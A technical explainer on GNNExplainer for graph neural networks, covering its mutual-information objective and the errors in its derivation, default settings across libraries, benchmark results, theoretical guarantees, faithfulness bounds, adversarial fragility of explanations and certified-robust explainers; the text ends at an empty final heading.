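Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If $Y$ is the class and $p(y)$ is the probability of class $y$, then

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

With two classes and natural logarithms, entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 0.693 when both classes are equally likely. The model in the four-neighbour example gives the positive class a probability of 0.881, so the entropy is 0.365.

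Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know something else. Here that is a graph $G$ that varies at random. Mutual information is the amount by which this knowledge reduces the uncertainty:

$$H(Y \mid G) = \sum_g P(G = g)\, H(Y \mid G = g), \qquad I(Y; G) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G)$$

Suppose a coin toss decides whether edge $a$ is present in the four-neighbour example, while the other three edges stay. The probability of the positive class is 0.881 with the edge and 0.5 without it, so it is 0.690 when the result of the toss is unknown. The entropy of the class is then 0.619. Knowing the result lowers the entropy to 0.529 on average, so the mutual information between the class and the presence of $a$ is 0.090. For edge $d$, whose message is zero, the mutual information is 0.

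Cross-entropy compares a predicted distribution $q$ with a target distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p, q) = -\sum_y p(y) \log q(y)$$

If the target puts all its probability on one class $\hat{y}$, the cross-entropy reduces to $-\log q(\hat{y})$. With the positive class as the target, the full four-neighbour graph has a cross-entropy of $-\log 0.881 = 0.127$. This cross-entropy falls only when the target class becomes more probable, whereas entropy falls when the model becomes more certain of any class.

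### From the best subgraph to an average graph

Ying and colleagues start by looking for a subgraph $G_S$ of the computation graph, with node features $X_S$, that solves

$$\max_{G_S}\ H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S) \qquad \text{with } |G_S| \le K_M$$

They call this difference the mutual information between the prediction and the explanation. They define the limit $K_M$ as a number of nodes in one sentence and a number of edges in the next. The trained model is fixed, so the choice of subgraph does not change $H(Y)$. Maximising the difference therefore means minimising the second term.

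The objective is not strictly mutual information, because its second term is the entropy for one particular subgraph rather than an average over random subgraphs. The difference can therefore be negative, which true mutual information never is. In the four-neighbour example, keeping only edge $b$ gives a probability of 0.731 and an entropy of 0.582, which is higher than the full graph's 0.365. In effect, maximising the objective means finding a small subgraph on which the model is confident.

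Searching directly for the best subgraph is infeasible for all but tiny graphs. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* that a graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ candidate subgraphs. A graph with four edges has 16, and a molecule with 30 bonds has more than a billion.

The way around this is to make the subgraph random. Each edge $e$ is present with its own probability $A_e$, independently of the others, so the probability of a particular subgraph is

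$$P(G_S) = \prod_{e \in G_S} A_e \prod_{e \in G_c \setminus G_S} (1 - A_e)$$

where $G_c$ is the computation graph. The formula that Ying and colleagues print lacks the factor for absent edges and multiplies $A_e$ over the whole computation graph. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ have probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the full product gives the subgraph $\{a, b\}$ a probability of $0.9 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.8 = 0.324$. The printed one gives 0.009 for all 16 subgraphs, which do not add up to 1. Nothing later in the derivation depends on this slip.

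The objective is now to choose the probabilities that minimise the expected entropy, $\mathbb{E}[H(Y \mid G = G_S)]$. The minimum is the same as when searching over single subgraphs, because probabilities of 0 and 1 can select any one of them. But the edges are sampled independently, so their probabilities cannot represent a choice between alternatives. For example, if either of two edges is enough for a prediction and each has a probability of one half, both are absent a quarter of the time.

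The expectation still runs over $2^M$ subgraphs, so Ying and colleagues replace it with the entropy of a single average graph, in which each edge has weight $A_e$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid G = G_S)\big] \quad \longrightarrow \quad H\big(Y \mid G = \mathbb{E}[G_S]\big)$$

Ying and colleagues justify this step by Jensen's inequality. For a convex function $\varphi$, one that curves upward, the value at an average is at most the average of the values, $\varphi(\mathbb{E}[G]) \le \mathbb{E}[\varphi(G)]$. For a concave function, the inequality is reversed. They assume convexity and call the new objective an upper bound on the old one, but convexity makes it a lower bound. Minimising a lower bound does not necessarily reduce the original objective. An upper bound would require the entropy to be concave in the edge weights.

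The paper concedes that its convexity assumption fails for neural networks, and relies on the observation that the method often finds good explanations anyway. The average graph is thus a heuristic, without a guarantee in either direction. The four-neighbour example shows both directions when every edge has a probability of one half:

| Measure | Average over the 16 subgraphs | Value on the average graph |
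|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.507 | 0.582 |
| Cross-entropy with the positive class | 0.454 | 0.313 |

Here, the entropy computed on the average graph is higher than the expected entropy, as an upper bound should be. This would not hold for every set of messages, because entropy is concave in the logit only between about −1.54 and 1.54. Cross-entropy is convex in the logit everywhere, and this model's logit is linear in the edge weights, so the cross-entropy computed on the average graph can never exceed the expected cross-entropy.

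The two columns would agree if every edge weight were 0 or 1, because the average graph would then be an ordinary subgraph, and this is a good reason to push the weights toward 0 or 1. PGExplainer (Luo and colleagues) keeps the expectation and estimates it by sampling.

### The loss

GNNExplainer learns an edge mask, which gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1. Gradient descent works most easily on numbers that can take any value, so GNNExplainer adjusts an unrestricted number $M_e$ for each edge and passes it through a sigmoid to get the weight $\omega_e = \sigma(M_e)$.

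The version that Ying and colleagues optimise also replaces entropy with cross-entropy. They present this as a way to ask why the model predicted a certain class, but it also fixes a problem with entropy, which does not distinguish evidence for the prediction from evidence against it. In the four-neighbour example, keeping only $b$ gives the positive class a probability of 0.731, and keeping only $c$ gives it 0.269. The entropy is 0.582 in both cases, while the cross-entropies are 0.313 and 1.313. If the four messages were +1, +1, +1 and −2 and the explanation could contain only one edge, minimising entropy would select the −2 edge, on which the model confidently predicts the wrong class.

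With penalties added, the loss for the edge mask is

$$L(M) = -\log P_\Phi\big(\hat{y} \mid A_c \odot \sigma(M), X\big) + \alpha \sum_e \omega_e + \frac{\beta}{|E|} \sum_e h(\omega_e)$$

$$h(\omega) = -\omega \log \omega - (1 - \omega) \log (1 - \omega)$$

Here $P_\Phi$ is the model's probability, $A_c$ is the table of edges in the computation graph, and $\odot$ multiplies each edge by its weight. The first term favours masks that preserve the model's prediction. The size penalty, with strength $\alpha$, replaces the fixed limit $K_M$ and penalises every edge. The entropy penalty, with strength $\beta$, is computed from the mask weights, not the prediction. It is largest for a weight of one half and zero for a weight of 0 or 1.

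GNNExplainer can also learn a mask $F$ for the node features. Simply multiplying the features $X$ by this mask can miss a feature that matters when its value is zero, because multiplication leaves zero unchanged. Ying and colleagues instead give the model $Z + (X - Z) \odot F$, where $Z$ holds feature values drawn at random from the data. A fully masked feature then takes its value from $Z$ instead of being set to zero.

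### The algorithm and its settings

PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer* implements the method in these steps:

1. Take the trained model and the class to explain, usually the one the model predicts on the intact graph. Keep the model's parameters fixed throughout.
2. Give each edge a random starting value $M_e$ near zero, so that its weight starts near one half. If features are to be explained too, do the same for a feature mask.
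3. Run the model with each message multiplied by its edge weight and, if there is a feature mask, with the features multiplied by theirs.
4. Compute the cross-entropy with the class to explain. From the second round on, add 0.005 times the sum of the edge weights and 1.0 times the mean of their entropies. For the feature mask, add 1.0 times the mean weight and 0.1 times the mean entropy.
5. Compute the gradients and update the masks with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.01. In the first round, also record which edges have a nonzero gradient, and apply the later penalties only to those.
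6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until 100 rounds are complete, then return the weights.
7. To get a subgraph, keep the edges whose weights exceed a threshold.

The code in step 3 leaves out the random replacement of features, so an important feature with the value zero can look irrelevant.

Finally, Ying and colleagues chose the highest threshold that left an explanation of at least size $K_M$, and included all edges with tied weights. They then kept only the connected piece containing the explained node, or the largest connected piece when explaining a prediction for a whole graph. An edge with no route to the target node cannot affect its prediction, so explanations of node predictions already tend to be connected. In graph classification, the model pools all the nodes, so several separate pieces can matter.

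The settings vary considerably between versions. DIG is another software library for graph learning:

| Setting | Ying and colleagues | PyTorch Geometric | DIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 100 to 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Size penalty per edge | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Entropy penalty on the edge mask | not given | 1.0 | 0.001 |

The two libraries' entropy penalties differ by a factor of a thousand, so two people who both report using GNNExplainer with default settings may have minimised quite different losses. Neither library includes the additional penalty that Ying and colleagues based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges and node degrees. DIG leaves the feature mask off by default, and its documentation advises against turning it on.

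The size penalty is summed over edges and the entropy penalty is averaged, so their balance also depends on the number of edges in the graph. In PyTorch Geometric, each edge in a 100-edge graph still adds at most 0.005 to the size penalty, but its entropy is weighted by only 0.01. The documentation suggests adjusting the size penalty to the average node degree.

With these defaults, the optimisation usually stops well before the weights reach 0 or 1. An Adam step typically changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate, so 100 steps of 0.01 can move $M_e$ by roughly 1. A weight that starts at 0.5 therefore typically stays between about 0.27 and 0.73. This makes the returned weights more useful as a ranking than as probabilities that an edge belongs to the explanation. Results can also be sensitive to the choice of a fixed cut-off. *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (Patel and Ganguly,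 2026), which applies the method to sprays of particles from proton collisions, counts an edge as important if its weight is above 0.51.

The random start can also influence the ranking. In a molecule with 30 atoms, the starting values of $M_e$ have a standard deviation of about 0.26, roughly a quarter of the maximum movement of about 1. This may partly explain why Di Mauro and colleagues often got inconsistent rankings when they ran the explainer five times on each graph. Anyone using the method should at least repeat it from several starting points.

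The number of rounds does not depend on the number of edges, though each round takes longer on a larger graph. GNNExplainer therefore needs much less computation than occlusion for a node with 10,000 edges in its computation graph, but more for a molecule with 30 bonds.

### The mask in the four-neighbour example

In the four-neighbour example, the masked logit is $2\omega_a + \omega_b - \omega_c$. The cross-entropy for some of the possible subgraphs is:

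| Edges kept | Logit | Probability of the positive class | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| b | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| a | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| a, b, c, d | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| a, b | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

Without penalties, the best mask keeps $a$ and $b$ and removes $c$, while $d$ can have any weight. Its loss is 0.049, compared with 0.127 for the full graph, because removing $c$ removes the evidence against the class. He and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear one-layer networks. With a size penalty, $d$ also goes to zero, so the mask no longer distinguishes $c$, which counted against the prediction, from $d$, which had no effect.

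The explanation $\{a, b\}$ makes the model more confident than it originally was. Luo and colleagues compute the cross-entropy against the original probabilities of all classes instead of the predicted class alone. With that target, the loss is 0.406 for $\{a, b\}$ but 0.365 for $a$ alone, which reproduces the original probability exactly. This seemingly minor change of target can therefore remove $b$ from the explanation.

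The size penalty can also remove edge $b$. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are fully kept, $c$ and $d$ are at zero, and there is no entropy penalty. As $\omega_b$ starts to fall from 1, the cross-entropy rises at a rate of $1 - \sigma(3) = 0.047$ and the size penalty falls at a rate of $\alpha$. Edge $b$ therefore stays fully in the explanation only while $\alpha$ is below about 0.047. When $\alpha$ is between 0.047 and 0.119, the best weight for $b$ is between 0 and 1, for example 0.44 when $\alpha = 0.08$. When $\alpha$ is above 0.119, the best weight is zero.

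The default size penalty of 0.005 is well below these limits, but the limits depend on how confident the model is. If every message were five times as large, the original logit would be 10 and the probability almost 1, so extra evidence would hardly reduce the cross-entropy. With the same size penalty and no entropy penalty, the best weight would be 0.76 for $a$ and zero for $b$, although $b$ would still supply half as much evidence as $a$. An edge can therefore get a low weight even if it contributed to the prediction, because the model was already confident without it.

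For the same reason, weights from different predictions are hard to compare. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses the same kind of loss but masks nodes instead of edges. The mask shows which steps in a language model's written reasoning matter to a GNN that predicts the outcome. Before comparing graphs, the method divides each step's weight by the average weight in its graph. The paper warns that the scores explain the GNN, not the language model that wrote the steps.

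### The original experiments

To test the method against known answers, Ying and colleagues built graphs containing planted motifs, small structures that determine the node labels:

| Dataset | Base graph | Planted motifs | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | a random graph of 300 nodes | 80 five-node houses | 4 |
| BA-Community | two BA-Shapes graphs | houses | 8 |
| Tree-Cycles | a balanced binary tree | 80 six-node cycles | 2 |
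| Tree-Grid | a balanced binary tree | 80 three-by-three grids | 2 |

"BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a kind of random graph in which a few nodes have very many edges. In BA-Shapes, a node's class shows whether it is at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside all houses. The researchers also added some random edges as noise. In BA-Community, nodes also have features, and each class combines a node's role with the half of the graph it belongs to. The trained GNNs classified at least 95% of nodes correctly.

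The test treats explanation as edge classification. Edges inside the motif are the correct answers, the explainer's weights are the scores, and AUC measures accuracy. One baseline scored edges by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to each edge, and the other used the attention weights of a separately trained GAT. Ying and colleagues reported that GNNExplainer beat the baselines by 17.1% on average, with the largest gain, 43.0%, on Tree-Grid.

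These are relative gains, and they vary a lot. The next table takes the gradient scores and the original GNNExplainer scores from *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (2021). The last column comes from a later run in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022):

| Dataset | Gradient | GNNExplainer | GNNExplainer, later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.882 | 0.925 | 0.851 |
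| Tree-Cycles | 0.905 | 0.948 | 0.509 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.667 | 0.875 | 0.573 |

GNNExplainer improved on the plain gradient by about 5% on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles. On Tree-Grid, it improved on the table's gradient score by 31%; a 43.0% gain corresponds to a baseline AUC of 0.612. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) lists an AUC of 0.836 for BA-Community.

The later run is much less favourable, and its result on Tree-Cycles is no better than chance. The original numbers do not carry over to every setup, though they may still be correct for their own, since differences in the trained models or the explainer's settings could account for the drop. Other comparisons give mixed results. In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey that reran several methods, GNNExplainer came first on BA-Community but not on BA-Shapes. In *Graph Additive Models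 disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026), it reached an average AUC of 0.94 on one newer dataset with known answers and 0.72 on another. Researchers still use the original graphs, including in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which tests explainers that can add edges as well as remove them.

Ying and colleagues set the size limit $K_M$ on the planted graphs to the size of the known answer. This does not affect the AUC, which depends only on the ranking, but it gives the subgraphs in their figures the right size, such as six edges for a house. They also kept only one connected piece because they knew that the true explanations were connected. Someone explaining a new prediction would not know the size of the answer or whether it is connected. On real data, where the answer was unknown, they set the limit to 10.

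One of the two real datasets was Reddit-Binary, which contains 2,000 online discussions. Each node is a user, and an edge means that one user replied to another. The model had to tell question-and-answer threads from general discussions. For question threads, GNNExplainer highlighted two or three users who replied to many users with few connections, which fits a handful of experts answering many people. For discussions, it highlighted tree-like patterns. These explanations were judged to make sense but were not scored quantitatively.

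The other was the set of 4,337 molecules, which Ying and colleagues call MUTAG. Besides the ring and the chemical groups, their explainer marked carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen as the important atom types, while the gradient baseline also gave high scores to irrelevant ones. Ying and colleagues also aligned the explanations of ten molecules and took the median of each edge to get a typical pattern for the mutagenic class, in which the NO₂ group was visible.

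The name MUTAG is confusing because *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark of explainers, uses it for a dataset of only 188 molecules. More recent work such as *NICE* (2026) calls the larger set Mutagenicity. Scores reported for "MUTAG" are therefore comparable only if they come from datasets with the same number of molecules.

Researchers also disagree about the correct explanation for these molecules. Ying and colleagues counted the carbon ring as part of it. Luo and colleagues accepted only NO₂ and NH₂, because carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and harmless molecules, and they scored explainers only on the mutagenic ones. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* also excludes NH₂, because its presence correlates very little with the label, and considers a benzene ring with NO₂ attached to be the only structure that separates the classes. When Luo and colleagues ran GNNExplainer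 on one of the molecules, it returned the carbon rings and part of an NO₂ group. They counted the rings as an error, although the original GNNExplainer paper had treated a highlighted ring as a success.

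## What a mutual-information mask is guaranteed to find, and where it fails

A basic test of GNNExplainer is to work out what the mask would contain if the optimisation succeeded completely, which one can do exactly for small networks. This test doesn't require an agreed right answer, whereas judging a highlighted carbon ring as a success or an error depends on who decided what the right answer was.

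### An objective that ignores the class

Take a node with three neighbours whose messages are +2, +2 and −3. The logit is 1, so the model predicts the positive class with a probability of 0.731. If the explanation may contain only one edge, the choices are:

| Edge kept | Probability of the positive class | Entropy | Cross-entropy with the positive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| either +2 edge | 0.881 | 0.365 | 0.127 |
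| the −3 edge | 0.047 | 0.191 | 3.049 |

Minimising entropy selects the evidence against the prediction, as with the −2 edge in the previous section. The selected subgraph gives the predicted class a probability of 0.047, although Ying and colleagues remark that the subgraph with the least uncertainty in effect maximises that probability. Minimising cross-entropy selects a +2 edge.

Averaging over random subgraphs, as true mutual information does, would not help, because mutual information measures how much knowing whether an edge is present reduces uncertainty about the class, whichever class the edge favours. If each of the three edges is present with probability one half, the mutual information between an edge's presence and the class is 0.124 for the −3 edge and 0.044 for each +2 edge.

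*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) does use the averaged quantity. It calls a classifier explainable if some explainer's explanations stay below a given average size and the full graph adds little information about the prediction once the explanation is known. This requirement applies to an explainer's behaviour over many graphs, so we cannot use it to judge one explanation of one prediction.

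The error in the example also depends on the size limit. With two edges allowed, the two +2 edges together have an entropy of 0.090, lower than any other choice. With no limit, minimising entropy always selects the right edges in a network that only adds messages, because the lowest entropy belongs to the sum furthest from zero. The full logit is positive, so the positive messages outweigh the negative ones, and keeping only the positive ones gives that sum. Cross-entropy favours the predicted class under any limit, which is a good reason to use it even if only the model's confidence matters.

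### What the best mask keeps

He and colleagues prove two propositions about the best possible mask. The first concerns a network with one linear layer that adds up its messages. If $m_u$ is the message from neighbour $u$ and $\omega_u$ is the weight on its edge, the mask has to minimise

$$-\log \sigma(z), \qquad z = \sum_u \omega_u m_u$$

This loss falls whenever $z$ rises. Raising $\omega_u$ raises $z$ if $m_u$ is positive and lowers it if $m_u$ is negative, whatever the other weights are. The best mask therefore gives a weight of 1 to every edge with a positive contribution and 0 to every edge with a negative one. An edge that contributes nothing can have any weight.

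He et al. state this result for mutual information, but their proof uses the cross-entropy with the predicted class. For a network this simple, the result also holds for entropy, provided there is no size limit.

The second proposition covers deeper networks, one edge at a time. Hold all the other weights fixed and let one edge's weight $\omega_e$ vary from 0 to 1:

- If $\partial z / \partial \omega_e > 0$ over the whole range, the best weight is 1.
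- If $\partial z / \partial \omega_e < 0$ over the whole range, the best weight is 0.

The proof is the same because $z$ keeps rising with the weight in the first case and keeps falling in the second. In the row $p - q - v$, the output was $1 + 2\omega_2 + \omega_1\omega_2 + \omega_2^2$. Its derivative with respect to $\omega_2$ is $2 + \omega_1 + 2\omega_2$, which is always positive. Its derivative with respect to $\omega_1$ is $\omega_2$, which is positive whenever the other edge has nonzero weight. Both edges therefore get a weight of 1, although removing the edge with weight $\omega_2$ lowers the output by 4 and removing the other lowers it by only 1.

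Without penalties, the ideal mask records only the sign of each edge's effect, not its size. The mask also tends to lose information about size long before it reaches its optimum. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each gradient by its recent magnitude, so the weight of a very influential edge moves about as fast as that of a slightly influential one.

### How well real masks follow the sign

If the propositions describe what GNNExplainer does in practice, a method that needs much less computation should reproduce its masks. He and colleagues call this method Positive Gradients. It gives an edge a score of 1 if its gradient is above a small threshold and 0 otherwise. They compare the two methods' masks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the masks are proportional to each other and 0 when they have no edges in common.

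The Negative Evidence task matches the theory most closely. In it, a one-layer network with no bias predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. The task comes from an earlier benchmark, in which GNNExplainer could not distinguish negative evidence from irrelevant edges. He and colleagues trained the network on four graphs and tested it on a fifth, where it made no mistakes. They turned off the entropy penalty, set the size penalty to 0.001 and raised the learning rate to 0.5 so that the mask would converge. The average similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients was 0.998, both in this task and in a version with three colours.

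Running GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as its target, then subtracting the second mask from the first, may recover the missing negative evidence. In the same experiment, the resulting mask had an average similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients, which can be positive or negative.

This number is weak evidence of whether the remedy recovers the sizes of the effects, because neighbours of the same colour have identical features and so don't differ in effect size. In the four-neighbour example, the subtraction gives 1, 1, −1 and 0 for messages of 2, 1, −1 and 0. The cosine similarity is still 0.943, although the mask no longer shows that $a$ matters twice as much as $b$. The remedy is also designed for two classes. With more, the user has to choose a rival class as the target.

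In a harder task, where a four-layer network with ReLU predicts a node's distance from an infection, the similarity fell to 0.847. Even that score is weaker support than it looks, because any two masks without negative numbers tend to be fairly similar. A mask with the same weight on every edge would reach 0.847 if about 72% of the edges had positive gradients. This is a real concern because, with 100 rounds at a learning rate of 0.003, the parameter behind each weight can move by only about 0.3, so a weight that starts at 0.5 stays between about 0.43 and 0.57. He et al. do include a full mask and a random one among their comparisons.

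On real data, the second proposition applies only to edges whose gradient keeps its sign. He and colleagues found that most edges met this condition in node classification, though slightly fewer did in deeper networks. Almost none met it in graph classification on two molecular datasets and one sentence dataset.

The task may not be the only cause of the contrast. The graph classifiers used mean pooling and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's output, and either could make an edge's effect change direction. Some models had also learned very little. The four- and five-layer GAT models had an AUC of 0.5 on the sentences, which is chance.

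He and colleagues still found that GNNExplainer resembled Positive Gradients in many of these models. For one prediction on Cora, the similarity was 0.957. GNNExplainer ignores the size of a gradient, which they suggest may be why plain gradients beat it on some real datasets.

### Edges that depend on each other

He and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis mostly concerns linear networks with two classes and that it treats edges individually. The second limit matters most for explanations, because a subgraph is useful precisely when its edges work together.

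In the earlier case where two edges are both needed, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, the best mask keeps both edges if the logit rises with $y$. But GNNExplainer starts each weight near one half, so $a + b$ starts slightly above or below 1, the point below which the ReLU is flat. If the sum starts above 1, the gradients are positive and both weights rise. If it starts below 1, both gradients are zero, so the prediction term doesn't raise either weight, and any size penalty pushes both down. Two essential edges can therefore end up with low weights because of their initial values.

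The second proposition does not rule this out, because it applies only when the gradient is positive over the whole range. It also gives only the best weight for one edge with the others held fixed, so a mask that can't be improved by changing any single edge's weight is not necessarily the best mask.

### Bounds on faithfulness and stability

A different kind of guarantee puts a limit on how bad an explanation can be. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, derived several such limits. They measure unfaithfulness by comparing the model's output on the full input with its output on the explanation alone, averaged over a set $K$ that contains the node and slightly altered copies of it:

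$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{u' \in K} \big\| f(G_{u'}) - f(t(E_u, G_{u'})) \big\|_2 \;\le\; \gamma\, \frac{1+|K|}{|K|}\, \|\Delta\|_2$$

The function $t$ removes everything that the explanation $E_u$ leaves out. For an explanation made of edges, $\Delta$ is the resulting change in the sum of the neighbours' vectors. The constant $\gamma$ is the product of the sizes of the weight matrices and the Lipschitz constants of the network's functions. A function's Lipschitz constant is the maximum rate at which its output can change with its input.

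In the four-neighbour example, the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so removing edges changes the probability by at most a quarter of the absolute value of the sum of their messages. The explanation $\{a, b\}$ leaves out messages that sum to −1, so the bound is 0.25, and the actual change is 0.072. The explanation $\{a\}$ leaves out +1, −1 and 0, which sum to zero, so the bound and the actual change are both zero, even though two of the omitted edges affect the output.

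The bound applies to the output of any explainer, even one that picks edges at random. It guarantees that an explanation cannot be very unfaithful if what it leaves out makes little difference to the neighbours' sum, but it does not guarantee that GNNExplainer finds a faithful explanation. It also tests only sufficiency, because the model is never run on the graph with the explanation removed.

For edges, the proof simplifies by using the same $\Delta$ for every altered copy, even though the procedure also rewires some of the node's edges. For node features, it replaces a sum of lengths with the length of the sum. The length of the sum is generally smaller, so this step is safe only as an approximation for tiny changes.

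Agarwal and colleagues also bound instability, which is the distance between the explanations of a node and of a slightly altered copy. They prove such bounds for three methods:

| Method | What limits the change in its explanation |
|---|---|
| Gradient with respect to node features | a constant times the change in the features |
| GraphMask | a constant times the change in the vectors of an edge's two nodes |
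| GraphLIME, which fits a simpler model around the node | a term that depends on the noise added to the features |

The proof for gradients assumes that rewiring is rare and so leaves out the neighbours' contribution. As a result, it covers noise in the features but not the addition or deletion of edges.

GNNExplainer has no such bound. If it starts from a random initialization and two runs on the same graph give different masks, no bound of this form can hold, because the input change is zero, which makes the bound zero, while the explanation still changes.

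Agarwal and colleagues tested their bounds with nine methods, including two that give random explanations. On a graph of German credit applicants, no measured unfaithfulness exceeded its bound, and the gaps between the two were about ten times smaller than with a trivial worst-case bound. Ranking the methods by their bounds gave roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The bounds are therefore reasonably tight on that graph, but they could be looser on others without contradicting the theorem.

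The measurements themselves are more worrying than the bounds. Lower is better in every column of this selection:

| Method | Unfaithfulness, credit defaulters | Instability, credit defaulters | Unfaithfulness, Ogbn-arxiv | Instability, Ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.020 | 0.376 | 0.431 | 0.378 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.021 | 0.375 | 0.430 | 0.376 |
| PGExplainer | 0.028 | 0.364 | 0.338 | 0.381 |
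| GraphMask | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.586 | 0.125 |

On both datasets, GNNExplainer performs almost the same as random edges. Random edges had the lowest unfaithfulness on most of the datasets. This may be because many of these predictions depend mainly on a node's own features, so almost any set of edges preserves them. If so, a low unfaithfulness score is not evidence that the explainer has found influential edges.

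On Ogbn-arxiv, a citation network, GraphMask was the most stable of the four methods but the least faithful. High stability does not guarantee faithfulness, because an explainer that returned the same edges whatever the model did would be perfectly stable.

### How small changes to a graph change its explanation

Agarwal and colleagues altered graphs at random, but an adversary who chooses the changes can do much more damage. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, found that changing two edges could replace 70% of the edges in an explanation while the model's prediction stayed correct. The attack was not allowed to delete any edge of the original explanation. In their example, a GNN flags a social network account as malicious. If the account's owner connects it to carefully chosen normal users, the explainer may give those connections as the reason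 for the flag, and a moderator may start to suspect those users.

In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024), Li, Geisler and colleagues designed an attack against PGExplainer and found that the same altered graphs also misled GNNExplainer and two other methods. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) added increasing noise to the input. GNNExplainer's scores worsened faster and varied more than those of the paper's proposed method.

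Not all of these results show a fault in the explainer. An altered graph is a different input, and the model can predict the same class from different evidence. Suppose someone adds two edges with messages of +3 to the four-neighbour example. The class stays positive, but the new edges are now the two strongest. An explainer limited to two edges should then replace its whole explanation, yet by this attack's measure that correct change is a complete success for the attacker.

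*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* hypothesizes that small changes that preserve the prediction very likely also preserve the essence of what the model has learned. This is plausible for many random changes, but less so for an edge that an adversary chose for its effect. Checking whether it holds in a given case would require measuring how much the prediction depends on the new edges, for example by removing them. A changed explanation is a failure only if the prediction still depends on the old edges about as much as before.

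### What a certificate promises

Defences that merely work in tests tend to fail against a stronger attack. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, therefore built XGNNCert, which comes with a proof. It wraps an existing classifier and an existing explainer in a voting scheme:

1. Assign every possible pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups with a hash function, which gives the same answer every time. The default is 70 groups.
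2. Build one hybrid graph per group. It contains the input's own edges from that group, plus filler: all possible edges from about 30% of the other groups, whether or not the input contains them.
3. Classify every hybrid graph and take the majority class.
4. Run the explainer on the hybrid graphs that voted for this class. Each one votes for the edges with the highest scores, and the $k$ edges of the input with the most votes form the explanation.

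Because the filler does not depend on which edges the input contains, adding or deleting one edge changes only one hybrid graph, and $M$ changes affect at most $M$. For each affected graph, a candidate can lose one vote and its rival can gain one, so $M$ changes can reduce the candidate's lead by at most $2M$.

Suppose the predicted class wins by 50 votes to 20. After 14 edge changes, it still leads by at least 36 to 34. For the explanation, suppose $k = 5$ and we want at least two of the five edges to survive. This fails only if four edges outside the explanation, including any an attacker might add, overtake its second-ranked edge. If that edge has 40 votes and the fourth-ranked edge outside the explanation has 27, the lead is 13, which six changes cannot close. The certificate is valid for the smaller of the two numbers, which is six changed edges.

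The certificate guarantees that, for any attack that changes at most $M$ edges, the voting classifier predicts the same class and the voting explainer returns at least $\lambda$ of its original $k$ edges. This guarantee is deterministic, but it assumes that the attacker does not delete edges of the explanation, and it covers only whole-graph classification. Li and colleagues leave open whether their formula gives the largest $M$ for which the guarantee holds.

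One of XGNNCert's test sets, SG+House, consists of synthetic graphs with about 16 edges, some of which contain a planted house. On this set, the guarantee that at least two edges of the correct explanation survive holds for an average of 6.2 changed edges. The correct explanation has five edges according to the paper's text, but six according to its table of datasets. In a test with the attack from *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, changing two edges altered 0% to 7.4% of XGNNCert's explanation, depending on the dataset, compared with 48% to 84% for V-InfoR, an earlier defence without a proof.

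Robustness lowers accuracy, more on some datasets than on others. With PGExplainer and 70 groups, the share of returned edges that were correct fell only from 0.740 to 0.725 on SG+House, but from 0.531 to 0.373 on a set of molecules. The explainer also has to run up to 70 times.

The more important limitation is that the certificate applies to the voting system, not to the GNN that someone originally wanted to explain. Li and colleagues had to retrain their classifiers on hybrid graphs because, with 30 groups, the ordinary classifiers misclassified 35% to 65% of these graphs. Since the filler is the same for every input with the same nodes, each hybrid graph reflects only one group of the input's edges, or about one in 70 of its node pairs. The edges of a house will almost never all fall into one group, so a single vote can almost never depend on the whole house, whereas an ordinary GNN's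 prediction can. The certificate also guarantees only that the surviving edges were in the explanation before the attack, not that they are the right ones.

Certificates for other kinds of models are equally specific. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies which pixels matter in an image under any change up to a certain size. It relies on an average over many noisy copies of the image, which it has to estimate by sampling. *Certified Circuits* (2026) looks for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour and certifies that its selection stays the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset used in the search. Neither guarantee would cover a graph explanation when an edge is added.

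### Warning signs in a mask

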